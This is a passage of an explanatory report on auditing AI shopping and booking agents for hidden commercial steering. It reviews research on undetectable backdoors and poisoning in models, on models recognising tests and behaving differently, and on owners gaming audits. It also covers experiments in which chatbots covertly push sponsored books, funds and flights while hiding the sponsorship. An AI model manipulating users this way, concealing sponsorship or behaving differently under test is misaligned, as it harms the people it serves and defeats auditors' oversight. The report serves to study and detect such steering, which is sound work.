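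The last row shows how hard it is to detect rare steering when it looks like ordinary mistakes. If an agent steers in 1% of sessions, it can raise the sponsored product's share by at most one percentage point. A checker needs 299 sessions to find one case if she can recognise each case, but about 37,800 sessions in each group if each case looks like an ordinary error.

These numbers assume that the runs are independent and that the groups differ only in the payment. An operator or a researcher who writes the agent's instructions can meet these conditions, but ordinary users can't, however many sessions they pool. If someone published the commissions, users could check whether airlines that pay more also get more bookings, but those airlines might also have better flights.

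### Planted behaviour that no efficient test can find

No practical amount of testing can reveal some kinds of hidden behaviour. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies backdoors, mechanisms that a dishonest trainer hides in a model. Anyone with the secret key can get the output they want by slightly changing an input. In the paper's example, a bank hires a firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm then charges applicants to tell them which tiny change to the requested amount will guarantee approval. The bank tests the model on ordinary applications and finds nothing wrong.

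The paper proves two main results, for different kinds of access. The first applies to a tester with black-box access. It assumes, as much of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Under this assumption, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to a model from any training procedure, and no efficient test will distinguish the backdoored model from the honest version. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem. The theorem does not rule out detection by searching every possible input, but that search would take impossibly long.

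The second result is that some backdoors escape every efficient test, even when the tester has the training data and white-box access to the model. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for particular ways of training simple networks with one hidden layer, and the proof requires stronger assumptions about the difficulty of specific mathematical problems. Both results concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. Neither covers a shopping agent built on a large language model, though Goldwasser and colleagues expect the risk to be widespread.

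Commercial steering can still be detected. By definition, the inputs that trigger one of these backdoors are vanishingly rare in ordinary data, but an operator that wants to earn commissions needs to influence ordinary requests often. Doing so changes the sponsored share, and a large enough paired test can detect the change. An operator also has easier methods than cryptography, such as adding a line to the system prompt.

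A sponsor might try to avoid the need for a rare trigger by putting the trigger on its own product page, where every customer's agent would read it. Srivastava proves a related result, that someone with a secret key can set off hidden behaviour in every real session while a tester who makes up her own inputs has almost no chance of finding it. But a tester who sent the agent to the sponsor's real page would also set off the behaviour. The risk of missing it is greatest when tests examine the model apart from the service that customers use.

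How a backdoor is planted also matters. Some attackers tamper only with the labels on training examples, marking which inputs should trigger the behaviour. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that such a backdoor can't have this kind of protection. If training on those labels teaches the model the attacker's rule, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the rule too. This helps a defender who has already collected examples of triggered inputs, but it doesn't let her determine whether a model that looks normal has a backdoor.

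Evidence about the training itself could fill the gap, such as a proof that the trainer ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because their second kind of backdoor is hidden in them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that it is sometimes possible to weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it, if the task has suitable mathematical properties. It is unknown whether choosing a flight has these properties.

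### Behaviour under test and in ordinary use

A test is informative about ordinary use only if the agent behaves the same way in both. Current models can often recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 models, and all of them could tell records of tests from records of real use better than chance. How much this changes their behaviour is less clear. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models that remarked on being tested behaved much as they otherwise would.

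*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) states the problem as a theorem. Testers see a model's behaviour in a limited set of situations, and the model may respond to clues that it is in one of them. If two models behave identically in all those situations but differently elsewhere, the tests cannot distinguish them. This conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumptions. The theorem does not show how likely a model is to behave differently outside tests, and it would not apply if testers could make their sessions look exactly like a customer's.

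The firm that runs a service may also detect a test, even if its model doesn't. Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) describes such a case, based on internal documents. Meta realised that Japanese regulators were judging its efforts against scams by searching its public library of advertisements. Its staff found the most popular search terms, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. The regulators' searches were then no longer a fair sample, and they gave a cleaner picture than regulators would otherwise have seen. Meta disputes that this was misleading, since it removed those advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library.

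If an auditor can reach a system only through an interface that its owner provides for audits, the owner can connect a different model to that interface. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) points out that the auditor's verdict then applies to the interface and not to the platform. A benchmark of good behaviour doesn't solve this if the owner knows the benchmark, because the owner can choose answers that satisfy it, as *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) proves.

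The owner may need to change only a few answers to pass an audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) considers an audit that compares how often a model says yes to two groups of people. If the audit has 400 queries, split equally between the groups, and the gap is one percentage point above the limit, the owner can pass by changing two answers. If the auditor already knows the true answers to five of the queries and the owner can't tell which five, the chance of catching the owner is still only about 2.5%.

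Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the audit inside a larger set of queries. The owner commits to answers for, say, 2,000 queries, and the auditor uses encryption to retrieve 400 of them without revealing which. The owner could be 95% sure of passing by changing about 220 of the 2,000 answers, and the same five known answers would then expose it 44% of the time. The true chance of exposure may be lower, because the owner might need fewer changes. The method also needs the owner's cooperation, and they have demonstrated it on models that give yes-or-no answers. An agent's choices depend on live prices and web pages, so the owner would find it much harder to commit to them in advance.

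Another remedy is to collect records from ordinary customers, since an operator can't treat them all as testers. Ana's booking qualifies because she used a real card and wanted to fly, but it is only one session. With enough of these records, an auditor could compare customers' bookings with test bookings. If a sponsored airline got 35% of the test bookings and 60% of the customers' bookings on the same routes and dates, the agent might be behaving differently under test. Before concluding that, the auditor would have to rule out that the customers wanted different flights.

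## Experiments on whether people notice that an agent is steering them

Collecting enough customers' records to audit an agent takes organisation, but any customer can form an impression of their own session. If people could usually tell when an agent was steering them, Ana could rely on her sense that a session had been fair, and complaints would expose a dishonest operator. Researchers have tested whether people can tell by instructing chatbots to steer them and then finding out what they noticed.

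### Choosing a book from a biased assistant

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on shopping. It reports two experiments with 2,012 US residents who regularly read eBooks. The researchers preregistered both, recording their predictions and planned analyses before collecting the data. Each participant chose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles priced between $2.99 and $10. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books each participant saw as sponsored.

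Most participants described what they wanted to an AI assistant, which fetched five matching books at a time, one of them sponsored. The assistant ran on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b. There were five conditions, with about 400 people in each:

- **Search placement:** an ordinary search page listed the sponsored books first, without labels.
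- **Chat placement:** the assistant showed the sponsored book first but gave every book its original description.
- **Active persuasion:** the assistant had instructions to push sponsored books strongly and never to mention the sponsorship.
- **Labels and a warning:** the assistant pushed just as hard, but participants read beforehand that it would promote some products, and those products carried a "Sponsored" label.
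- **Concealed persuasion:** the assistant had instructions to push sponsored books subtly enough to avoid suspicion.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection accuracy | Kept the book | Kept it after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Active persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
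| Labels and a warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Search placement barely raised that rate, and replacing the search page with a chat made no significant difference. Instructing the assistant to persuade nearly tripled the rate. Concealment made the assistant less effective, but it still sold far more sponsored books than placement alone. The five models didn't differ significantly in any condition.

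### What participants noticed

After the choice, Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes saw a list of all the books from their session and marked the ones the assistant or search page seemed to favour. Detection accuracy was the share of marked books that were sponsored. A participant who marked two books, one of them sponsored, scored 50%, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

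The score therefore depends on both noticing a bias and identifying the right books, and most people didn't notice a bias. Under active persuasion, only 22.3% noticed anything, but on average 80.1% of the books those people marked were sponsored. If they had all marked only sponsored books, the average score would have risen from 17.9% to just 22.3%.

Some of the people who reported a bias were probably guessing. With search placement, 11.7% reported a bias, but only 24.4% of the books they marked were sponsored, about what random marking would produce. With concealed persuasion, 14.6% reported a bias, which is statistically indistinguishable from the rate with either kind of placement.

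The yes-or-no question may understate what people knew. Everyone in the label condition had read the warning and seen the labels, yet 60% reported no bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that these participants noticed the labels but didn't connect them to how the assistant described the books. Some may also have thought that an openly labelled promotion doesn't count as bias.

On a five-point scale, participants rated their overall experience at 4.16 under both active persuasion and chat placement, compared with 3.85 for search, so a good review of a shopping agent is also weak evidence that the agent is honest.

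### Whether the steering was manipulation

Salvi and colleagues call their assistants' behavior manipulation, but some of their results seem to be evidence against that. Participants could keep their book or take $1 instead, and the share who kept it didn't differ significantly between conditions. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion conditions and by 3.2 points with chat placement, where the assistant hadn't tried to persuade anyone.

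The researchers had predicted no drop, and they take the small drop as a sign that the assistant had genuinely convinced people. The drop is larger than it looks, because most participants had already taken the dollar. Under active persuasion, about 152 people first kept their book, and 26 of them, roughly one in six, gave it up after the debriefing. Five others switched from the dollar to the book.

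Wanting the book doesn't rule out manipulation, since a reader who has been misled will also want what she was sold. The offer tests whether she values the book at more than $1, not whether she would have preferred another. Suppose the sponsored book is worth $3 to her, and a rival that the assistant talked down is worth $6. She keeps the sponsored book both times and is still $3 worse off.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes harm in the process of manipulation from harm in its outcome. The process is always harmful because it undermines a person's ability to reason about a decision, but it does not always lead to a harmful outcome. Whether people keep their books is evidence about the outcome, while the assistant's methods are better evidence about the process.

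Under active persuasion, the assistant described sponsored books in 67 more words on average than other books. It also used more superlatives for the sponsored books and tied them more often to the reader's tastes, but it rarely made outright false claims. It gave the other books caveats or flat, minimal descriptions, and these two tactics were most strongly associated with choosing a sponsored book. The researchers didn't assign the tactics at random, so the tactics may not have caused the choices.

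The assistant warned readers off a rival book because nobody had sponsored it, but a reader who sees the warning will assume that the assistant has a reason to doubt the book. This misleads her even if every word of the warning is true, so the unlabelled conditions count as manipulation. Whether the label condition counts is less clear, because the promotion was open, although few participants seem to have discounted the advice.

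The experiment measures how steering changed people's choices, but it can't show how much money or quality they lost. Sponsorship was random, so sponsored books were on average as cheap and as good as the others. A real sponsor might pay for promotion because its product is overpriced, or because it suits some customers unusually well. *The price of advice*, by Zac and Gal, reports a shopping experiment that gives some evidence on financial cost. According to ProMarket, chatbots directed users to established brands at higher prices, without a clear improvement in quality.

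### When the promoted option is worse

Other researchers have measured harm by including an option that is plainly worse. For *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) ran an online experiment with a final sample of 3,700 people, most of whom invested play money that converted into real pay. Each investor decided how much to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 units per purchase and 3% of the final value.

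For someone investing 100 units per period, the fees leave (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.18 in fund A and (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.18 in fund B. Gains and losses in the index change both figures by the same percentage, so B is better whatever the market does. For someone investing 45 units, A is better, leaving 39.13 compared with 37.83 in B. The two funds leave equal amounts when the investment is about 67 units.

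Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better of two funds. A separate group of 600 investors consulted a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini, which had instructions to promote one of the funds, chosen at random. In this group, 87.2% chose the better fund when the chatbot promoted it, but only 34.4% did when it promoted the worse one. The same model identified the better fund in 99% of trials when the researchers asked it to, so incompetence doesn't explain its bad advice. Although the chatbot had a large effect on choices, choosing the worse fund cost an investor who put in 100 units only about 2% of her final savings.

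In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 participants hypothetical decisions, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants talked to a neutral agent, an agent with a hidden objective, or an agent with a hidden objective and a list of psychological tactics. In the financial scenarios, which included products that were excessive or didn't exist, about 60% of decisions shifted to a harmful option with either manipulative agent. With the neutral agent, the rate was 28.3% according to the paper's results and 35.8% according to its abstract.

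The tactics did not significantly increase harmful choices, although they may have made people more suspicious. In the financial scenarios, 28.9% of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive unprompted when the agent used tactics, compared with 13.2% when it had only the hidden objective and none with the neutral agent. Each group had only about 40 people, so the difference between the two manipulative agents is about six people. Most participants still found these agents helpful (78.9% with tactics and 86.8% without).

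So looking out for guilt trips or false urgency won't protect a user very well. The much larger study by Akbulut and colleagues supports this. In nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, the researchers gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal, sometimes with instructions to use manipulative techniques. How often the model used such techniques did not consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

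### What labels and warnings change

If people can't detect steering unaided, an operator could tell them about it. In the eBook experiments, labels and a warning raised the share of people who noticed bias from 22.3% to 39.9%, but sponsored choices fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95% interval, adjusted for the number of comparisons, runs from a reduction of 15.2 points to an increase of 3.8, so the labels may have had a moderate effect that the study was too small to confirm. The comparison is also slightly less reliable than one within a single experiment, because the researchers ran the label condition about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with new participants.

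Greubel and colleagues tested a vaguer disclosure. They presented the chatbot to some investors as their bank's adviser and told them that another participant, playing the bank, would get a bonus depending on which fund the investor chose. When this chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35.2% of investors chose the better one, almost the same as the 34.4% without the disclosure. The estimate rules out a protective effect of more than about 9 percentage points. But investors didn't know which fund earned the bonus, so they couldn't tell which way to correct for it.

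People may also overlook a label. For *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot resembling ChatGPT that put product placements in its answers, and tested it on 179 people. Even with a disclosure on the page, 49% noticed no advertisements. Participants rated answers with undisclosed advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers with none, but found the chatbot less trustworthy when the page carried the disclosure. Users may therefore place more trust in an operator that hides its advertisements than in one that labels them.

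### Why the detection rates differ

An earlier experiment found a much higher detection rate. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), 528 people discussed two Haruki Murakami novels with a GPT-4 chatbot that steered them toward one or the other. About 61% recognised that it was trying to influence them. The table compares how the researchers measured suspicion.

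| Experiment | What participants knew beforehand | Measure of suspicion | Rate with steering | Rate in comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabour and colleagues, hidden objective, financial | Nothing about the objective | Unprompted comments | 13.2% | 0% |
| Salvi and colleagues, concealed persuasion | Nothing about sponsors | Yes-or-no question | 14.6% | 10.7% |
| Salvi and colleagues, active persuasion | Nothing about sponsors | Yes-or-no question | 22.3% | 10.7% |
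| Salvi and colleagues, labels | The assistant would promote some products | Yes-or-no question | 39.9% | None with labels |
| Werner and colleagues | The chatbot served a seller | Yes-or-no question, with a bonus for correct answers | 61% | None |

Werner and colleagues told participants at the start that the chatbot acted for a seller who wanted to sell some books more than others. They also paid £2 to those who correctly identified whether it was steering them and, if so, toward which book. Participants had only two books to compare, which made the steering easier to spot than in a catalogue of thousands.

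The study had no group without steering, so the 61% who said the chatbot was steering them could include people who suspect every chatbot. However, few of that 61% seem to have been guessing, since 96.3% of them named the right book. If the 3.7% who named the wrong book were guessing, about as many others would have guessed right, which leaves roughly 57% of all participants who could tell they were being steered.

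Reversing the direction of the steering would have changed the choice of about 36% of participants overall. The effect remained significant among those who had correctly identified the direction, so noticing didn't protect them. Some of them may have seen the steering and agreed with it anyway, which would be reasonable when both novels are good.

Ana's situation is closer to the upper rows of the table, because nobody tells her that the agent works for someone else or asks her afterwards whether it seemed biased. She may also see less than the eBook readers, who could compare the assistant's descriptions of five books, while her agent shows her one flight and a few sentences of explanation. In her favour, she has more money at stake and can look up other flights. Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to search the web for the books, so their figures measure only what people can tell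 from the conversation. People may also become more suspicious as they gain experience with these agents, which a single-session experiment can't show.

### How much an impression is worth

In the eBook results, about 85 of every 100 people whose assistant covertly persuaded them noticed no bias, compared with about 89 of every 100 whose assistant only listed the sponsored book first. Suppose Ana starts out thinking the two kinds of assistant are equally likely. If she notices no bias, her estimate of covert persuasion should fall from 50% to 85/174, or 49%. If she notices a bias, it should rise to 15/26, or 58%. Even these small shifts may be too large, because the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

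If the agent uses active persuasion without trying to be subtle, the same calculation gives 47% if she notices nothing and 67% if she notices a bias. A feeling that the session was fair is almost worthless as evidence, but a suspicion about a particular product is worth following up, since the people who noticed active persuasion usually identified the right books.

Pooling many users' impressions can help reveal covert persuasion, but it takes far more people than comparing their choices. By the formula used earlier for comparing two rates, an auditor would need about 1,140 people in each group to distinguish covert persuasion from placement using the share who noticed a bias (14.6% against 10.7%). About 180 in each group would be enough if the auditor knew which products were sponsored and compared what people chose (40.7% against 26.8%).

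## Experiments on agents whose incentives are known

An auditor can detect steering by comparing customers' choices only if they know which products were sponsored. In a laboratory, researchers write the agent's instructions, decide which products are sponsored, and measure how much sponsorship changes the agent's choices.

### The paired test

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a commission would change which flight Ana's agent books. She could do the following:

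1. Save the flight listings and Ana's request, so that every run starts from the same flights, fares and wording, and use the same version of the model throughout.
2. Write two system prompts that differ in one line. In the first, airline P pays the operator a commission. In the second, airline Q pays it instead.
3. Run the task many times with each prompt, because a model's answers vary even when its input doesn't. Shuffle the order of the flights each time, since models favour some positions in a list.
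4. Count how often the agent books P under each prompt, and subtract.

If the agent books P in 60 of 100 runs when P pays and in 30 of 100 when Q pays, changing the payer changed P's booking rate by 30 percentage points. Any advantage P has from a better flight is the same in both groups and cancels out. The 30 points combine the bookings P gains by paying with those it loses when Q pays. A third group of runs with no sponsor would separate the two effects and give the difference that Qiu and Mei use to define commercial influence.

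Ana can't do step 2, since only the operator can edit the system prompt. Inventing a sponsor in her own message would test something else, because a model may give the system prompt more authority than it gives the user.

If the operator published its system prompt, a tester could copy it, give it to the same model and change the line about commissions. But this would test only the copy, not the service that customers use.

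### A sponsored flight at twice the price

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 23 models in roughly the same position as Ana's agent. The system prompt told each model that it worked for a booking company with sponsorship deals, and asked it to prioritise the sponsoring airlines. The researchers worded this as a suggestion, so that a model could decline without disobeying. Each model had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored flight cost about twice as much as the other. The researchers chose the sponsors at random for each run, so a bias toward particular airlines could not explain the results.

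Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. In a second experiment, the user asked to book with a specific airline that wasn't a sponsor. Wu and colleagues recorded whether the model brought up a sponsored flight anyway, which they call surfacing. When it did, they also checked whether it described the sponsored flight more favourably, left out prices or didn't mention the sponsorship.

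The table shows results for five of the models, averaged over user types and, where a model has them, reasoning levels. The last three columns cover only replies that mentioned the sponsored flight.

| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Brought it up unasked | Described it more favourably | Left out prices | Left out the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 96% | 0% | 37% |
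| Qwen-3 Next | 70% | 71% | 64% | 24% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 88% | 36% | 3% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 80% | 19% | 0% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 74% | 2% | 0% | 98% |

The researchers found no false statements about price, duration or stopovers in any reply, so a user who checked every fact would have found nothing wrong. The models also failed in different ways, which a single honesty score would hide. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the sponsored flight least often of these five and almost never talked it up, but was also the least likely to mention the sponsorship.

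Models recommended the sponsored flight 64.1% of the time to users who seemed well off and 48.6% of the time to users who seemed poor. An auditor who posed only as a student on a budget could therefore underestimate how often the agent recommends sponsored flights to richer customers. The size of the commission mattered much less. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated this part of the study on GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Just Ask for a Table*. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by 78 to 80 points. Learning that the operator's commission is small therefore gives Ana little reassurance, at least if the agent runs on a model like this one.

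Wu and colleagues included the suggestion to favour sponsors in every run, so their rates have no comparison group. Without the suggestion, a model would presumably seldom pick a flight at twice the price. Maier and colleagues provide some evidence for this. Across ten models, the sponsored rate fell from 46.9% to 3.7% when the user told the model to disregard any instruction to favour sponsors. The suggestion therefore probably accounts for most of the rates Wu and colleagues found.

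### Repeating the test

The main result held when Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments on a mostly different set of twelve models, ten of them open-weight and two older ones from OpenAI. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, with rates from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. The two OpenAI models averaged 53%.

The researchers' first attempt gave very different numbers. They had written their own test code from the description in Wu and colleagues' paper, and three details that the description didn't cover threw off the results:

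- **The judge's word limit.** A second model read each reply and classified the recommendation. The code let it write only 64 tokens, and it used them all on hidden reasoning before giving a verdict. The code recorded every reply as unclear, and the sponsored rate came out at 4.7% instead of the roughly 65% they expected.
- **The location of the answer.** Some models returned their answer in a data field meant for reasoning. The code looked in the usual field, found nothing and saved an empty reply.
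- **What the judge could read.** The judge saw the tested model's private reasoning as well as its answer. The reasoning often repeated the word "sponsoring" from the system prompt, and the judge counted this as telling the user. The rate of hidden sponsorship came out at 3% instead of about 96%.

Each of these mistakes changed a rate by tens of percentage points, and two of them would have made the models look almost honest.

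After the researchers had fixed the code, the sponsored rate also depended on which model judged the replies. For the same 1,000 replies, it was 47% with GPT-4o as the judge, 65% with gpt-oss-120b and 71% with GPT-4o mini. The judges mostly agreed on the simple factual question of whether a reply brought up the sponsored flight, but they disagreed much more about whether it concealed the sponsorship. One judge found concealment in 5% of replies, and the other two found it in about a third.

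The published figures also need checking, because some are inconsistent. In their text, Wu and colleagues report Gemini 3 Pro's sponsored rate for poorer users as 27% in one place and 0% in another. They also report lower surfacing rates for Claude 4.5 Opus in the text (28% and 50%) than in the detailed results behind the table above.

One of the matches that Maier and colleagues report may be a coincidence. They estimate GPT-3.5's underlying preference for the sponsored flight at 0.81, close to 0.86 in the original paper. Their figure is in log-odds, where 0 means an even chance and 0.81 means about 69%. The original paper's formula also implies log-odds, but its results list 0.00 for Claude 4.5 Opus with extended reasoning, which never recommended the sponsored flight to well-off users. That value looks more like a probability. If the original figures are probabilities, the two results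 for GPT-3.5 are 69% and 86%.

Anyone relying on an audit's headline figure therefore needs the test code, the name of the judge and the raw replies, so that someone else can recount them. An audit that finds no steering should also show that its test can detect steering, for example by including an agent that the auditor has instructed to favour a sponsor. With the 64-token limit, even that agent would have shown almost no steering, and the auditor would have known that the test was faulty.

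### Whom the agent is told to serve

Wu and colleagues also tried instructing the models to serve only the customer's interests, only the company's, or both equally. Most models shifted in the direction they were told to, though many did so only partly. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, however, recommended the sponsored flight more often in all but one case, and often in more than 90% of runs, even when told to serve only the customer. In Maier and colleagues' version, GPT-4o's sponsored rate fell from 45% to 26% when it was told to serve only the customer.

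A statement such as "this agent acts only in your interest" is therefore weak evidence, even if it is in the operator's system prompt. The same prompt may also contain a line about sponsors, and someone has to test how the model behaves when given both.

Wadi and Ma's *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?* (2026), which *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) cites, attributes sponsorship bias in AI recommenders to the role that their instructions assign them. A tester could check this by keeping the sponsor the same and changing only the role, for example from "the traveller's assistant" to "the booking site's assistant". Someone who searched a system prompt only for payments and sponsors' names might miss the line that assigns the role.

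### Labels, endorsements and position on the page

The shop can also tell the agent about a payment. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online store that showed eight products in two rows of four. They asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to buy one for a typical shopper. They made 500 versions of the page for each of eight product types, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. The agent put its choice in a shopping cart, so the researchers could count its choices without a judge.

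They fitted a standard model of choice in which each product has a weight and its chance of selection is its share of the total weight. A label multiplies a product's weight by *e* raised to the label's estimated coefficient. For Claude Sonnet 4, the label "Overall Pick" has a coefficient of 1.06, so it multiplies the weight by about 2.89. A product with a 10% chance of selection without the label has a weight of 1 against a combined 9 for its rivals. The label raises its chance to 2.89 / (2.89 + 9), or 24.3%.

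The table shows how each label affects a product that starts with a 10% chance. The last column shows how much the seller could raise the price of an endorsed product before the higher price cancels the endorsement's benefit.

| Model | With "Sponsored" | With "Overall Pick" | Price increase the endorsement offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 24.3% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 19.9% | 65% |
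| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 42.6% | 138% |

A "Sponsored" label on the page made these agents slightly less likely to choose a product, while a suggestion in the system prompt made Wu and colleagues' models much more likely to recommend one. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that an agent can resist a seller's advertising and still favour its operator's sponsors. A tester who checks only how the agent responds to labelled advertisements could wrongly conclude that it resists commercial influence.

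The agents trust endorsements, so a shop could steer them by endorsing the products that earn it more. It could also influence them through product position. With eight identical products, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the one in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time, and moving that product to the middle of the top row would make the agent about five times as likely to choose it. Telling the agents to ignore position didn't help much. The bias also remained when they received the products as a plain text list, as they might from a shop that serves agents directly.

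These preferences can change without notice. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top. An audit of last month's model may therefore not apply to the one Ana is using. Allouah and colleagues conclude that agents need continuous auditing.

### A shop that exploits the agent

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents whose instructions mentioned no sponsor. The researchers built nine imitation marketplaces, including shops, food delivery and holiday lodging, and gave agents 52 shopping tasks. Each task had exactly one best product, which met all of the user's requirements and beat every other eligible product on each preference the user stated.

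The agents did every task in two versions of the marketplace, with the same products and prices. The control version was neutral. The other used eight common sales techniques to promote randomly chosen products, never the best one. They included:

- **Sponsored placement**, which puts paid products where shoppers see them first.
- **Drip pricing**, which leaves out part of the cost until later in the purchase.
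- **Preselected extras**, which the agent has to notice and remove.

The shops stated no false facts, and an agent could find every relevant fact before it paid.

Agents from five model families bought the best product in 78.6% of control runs but in only 17.3% of runs with all eight sales techniques at once. That combination is a harsh test, so the 17.3% figure doesn't estimate how often agents fail in real shops. Li and colleagues also tried each technique alone in one of the shops, using GPT-5.6 Sol with little reasoning. It bought the best product every time in the neutral version, 63.3% of the time with sponsored placement and 83.3% with drip pricing. Preselected extras were among five techniques that each lowered the rate by only 1.7 to 10 percentage points.

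Sponsored placement does more than get a product noticed. The researchers moved one inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top and changed nothing else. Before the move, the agent looked at the product in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. Afterward, it looked at the product in all 60 runs and bought it 48 times.

Drip pricing works on agents that settle on a price too early. The search results showed the true price of a basic version, but the version the user needed cost more, and its price appeared only on the product page. GPT-5.6 Terra bought the wrong product in 35 of 60 runs, always the one with the delayed price.

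With all eight techniques in place, more reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 51.7% to 90%. But when the shop had 2,112 products spread over 88 pages, the same model with high reasoning stopped on the first page in all 50 runs and never bought the best product, compared with 90% success in control runs. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), which tested six models, likewise found that reasoning changed which design tricks worked best but didn't remove the models' susceptibility to them.

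Li and colleagues tested software that an operator could add to reduce these failures. It made the agent write down the user's criteria before browsing and gave it a tool for checking its evidence before it paid. This raised GPT-5.6 Terra's success rate in the main shop from 11.7% to 66.7%, while similar advice in the system prompt raised it only to 30%.

### Two causes for the same receipt

Suppose again that Ana's agent books the $612 flight and passes over an equally good one at $540. The operator may have told the agent to favour airlines that pay commission. Or the operator may be honest, and the agent may have stopped looking when it reached the $612 flight, which the booking site had put in a paid slot at the top. Ana can't tell which happened from her receipt, because it is the same in both cases.

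Who should fix the problem depends on its cause. Qiu and Mei distinguish payments to a platform, a platform's preference for its own products, and interference by outsiders. They point out that all three can have similar visible effects but call for different remedies: disclosure, competition law and better security, respectively.

A tester can separate the two causes in Ana's case by changing one thing at a time. She first gives the agent the same flights in a neutral list. If it now books the $540 flight, the site's presentation was at least part of the problem. If it still books the $612 flight, she removes any mention of sponsors from the system prompt and tries again. If that doesn't help either, the agent may just be bad at comparing flights.

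Both causes can also be present at once. An operator could write an unbiased system prompt and then send its agent to a booking site that shares its advertising revenue with the operator. The site would deceive the agent while the operator was disloyal to the user, and a paired test of the system prompt would detect neither problem.

An agent may pass on an advertisement without identifying it as one. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examined public servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. The study collected 6,499 advertisements from 226 servers. Only 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9% of the links had concealed destinations. Even a labelled advertisement may not be disclosed to the user, because the label is only text that the model reads and the user sees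 it only if the model includes it in its reply.

### From a test agent to a commercial one

View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a travel blog article, objects that Wu and colleagues only showed that models follow instructions. It adds that the cheapest flight isn't always the best one for the user, and that nobody in the test asked about sponsorship. The point about price has some merit in general, but less here, because the two flights had comparable schedules and one cost about twice as much. Instruction-following also doesn't fully explain the results, because the models received the same suggestion but the five in the table followed it at rates ranging from 28% to 83%.

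The researchers' results show that an operator who wanted to steer customers could often do so with a single polite sentence of instruction, and that the model's replies would often not mention it. They don't show that ChatGPT, Grok or any travel firm's agent has been given such an instruction, because the researchers wrote the sponsorship instruction themselves.

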